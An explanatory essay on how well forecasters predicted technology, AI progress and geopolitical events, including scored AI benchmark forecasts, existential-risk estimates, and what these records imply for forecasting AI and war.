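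Forecasters were too cautious about some technologies, but they expected green technology to advance much faster than it did. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The median forecasts for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, but it actually cost $7.50. A general habit of expecting too little change would not explain both errors.

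Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate. The medians probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, but they did not beat the trend rule.

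The tournament also asked about the rest of the century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risk, so the scores do not help to choose between the two groups' estimates. The superforecasters' larger errors about AI are a reason to discount their low estimates of its dangers, but those errors concerned what AI can do rather than how much harm it causes.

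### AI forecasts since 2025

Since the tournament, most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd judged his own forecasts better than most, but they still predicted slower progress than occurred.

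| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

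AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

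Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts of AI scores on several tests at the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. Most of these forecasts looked no more than a year ahead, so errors about the pace of progress had less time to build up.

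Todd attributes his errors mainly to the choice of baseline. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. He also treated test scores as if they rose by equal steps, although a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20 per cent.

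Forecasters of AI progress must choose between the pace before 2024 and the pace since, much as forecasters of war must choose between data starting in 1816 and data starting in 1945. The latest data are not always the best baseline. They were the better guide for AI, but the quiet years after the Cold War led forecasters to expect less conflict than there has been since. Forecasters can check whether the causes of AI progress, such as more computing power and better training methods, are still operating, but the causes of peace are harder to observe.

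Forecasts of AI's effects on society were more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by the autumn of 2026, and there was none. Over these 18 months, assuming continuity was right for the economy but wrong for the technology. The difference matters for forecasts of war, which depend on how much governments and armies change as well as on what AI can do.

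### When continuity is the wrong assumption

In these records, forecasts that assumed continuity worked best for slow processes over short periods. Over five years, the no-change rule predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers as well as the specialists did. Over 25 years it did much worse, because more changes had time to occur. A ten-year forecast of AI and war falls between these two periods.

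Forecasts that assumed past patterns would continue did worst when a government made an unusual decision, as Russia's did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, or when the pace of a technology changed. A great-power war started by AI would involve both. Forecasters who expect the postwar peace to continue will probably be right in any given year, so their record would look excellent until such a war began.

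Even so, abandoning continuity altogether would be a poor strategy, because people can overcorrect quickly after a surprise. Within hours of the invasion of Ukraine, the crowd was almost certain that Kyiv would fall. It is better to start with the base rate and decide in advance how far specific evidence should move the forecast. The crowd on Metaculus put the probability of an invasion at 75 per cent five days before it began because it gave weight to the troops on the border.

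### How little the scores reveal about AI and war

No scored forecast has yet linked AI to war. The border and invasion forecasts did not involve AI, and the AI forecasts concerned test scores, revenue and use at work. A forecaster can be good at one kind of forecast and poor at the other. If the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are again underestimating AI progress, their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 should move from 2 per cent towards the 5 per cent they gave if progress is rapid. That correction still relies on their judgement of how dangerous rapid progress would be, which nobody has been able to test.

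That judgement is a conditional forecast of how much more likely a catastrophe becomes if AI advances quickly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that their skill on conditional questions is still unknown. Better forecasting tools may therefore improve estimates of whether China will blockade Taiwan next year before they improve estimates of how much AI changes that risk.

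The samples are small and the questions were not chosen at random. Tetlock and colleagues had 47 sets of answers, picked subjects that change slowly, and describe 1997 to 2022 as a placid period. A few different outcomes would have changed their results. For example, counting the disputed Sino-Indian border as a change would have worsened the 25-year border score from 0.15 to 0.17. It is also unclear whether top forecasters or domain experts are more reliable. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review, found surprisingly few studies that compare the two groups, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

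People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is put. A participant in the online discussion of the tournament's results pointed out that the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in 10,000, than when asked for a percentage. Experts are probably less affected, but nobody in the discussion could say by how much.

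More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including one about deaths from nuclear weapons. Eight years without a nuclear war would be 92 per cent likely if the risk were 1 per cent a year and 85 per cent likely if it were 2 per cent, so a peaceful result would do very little to show which estimate was right.
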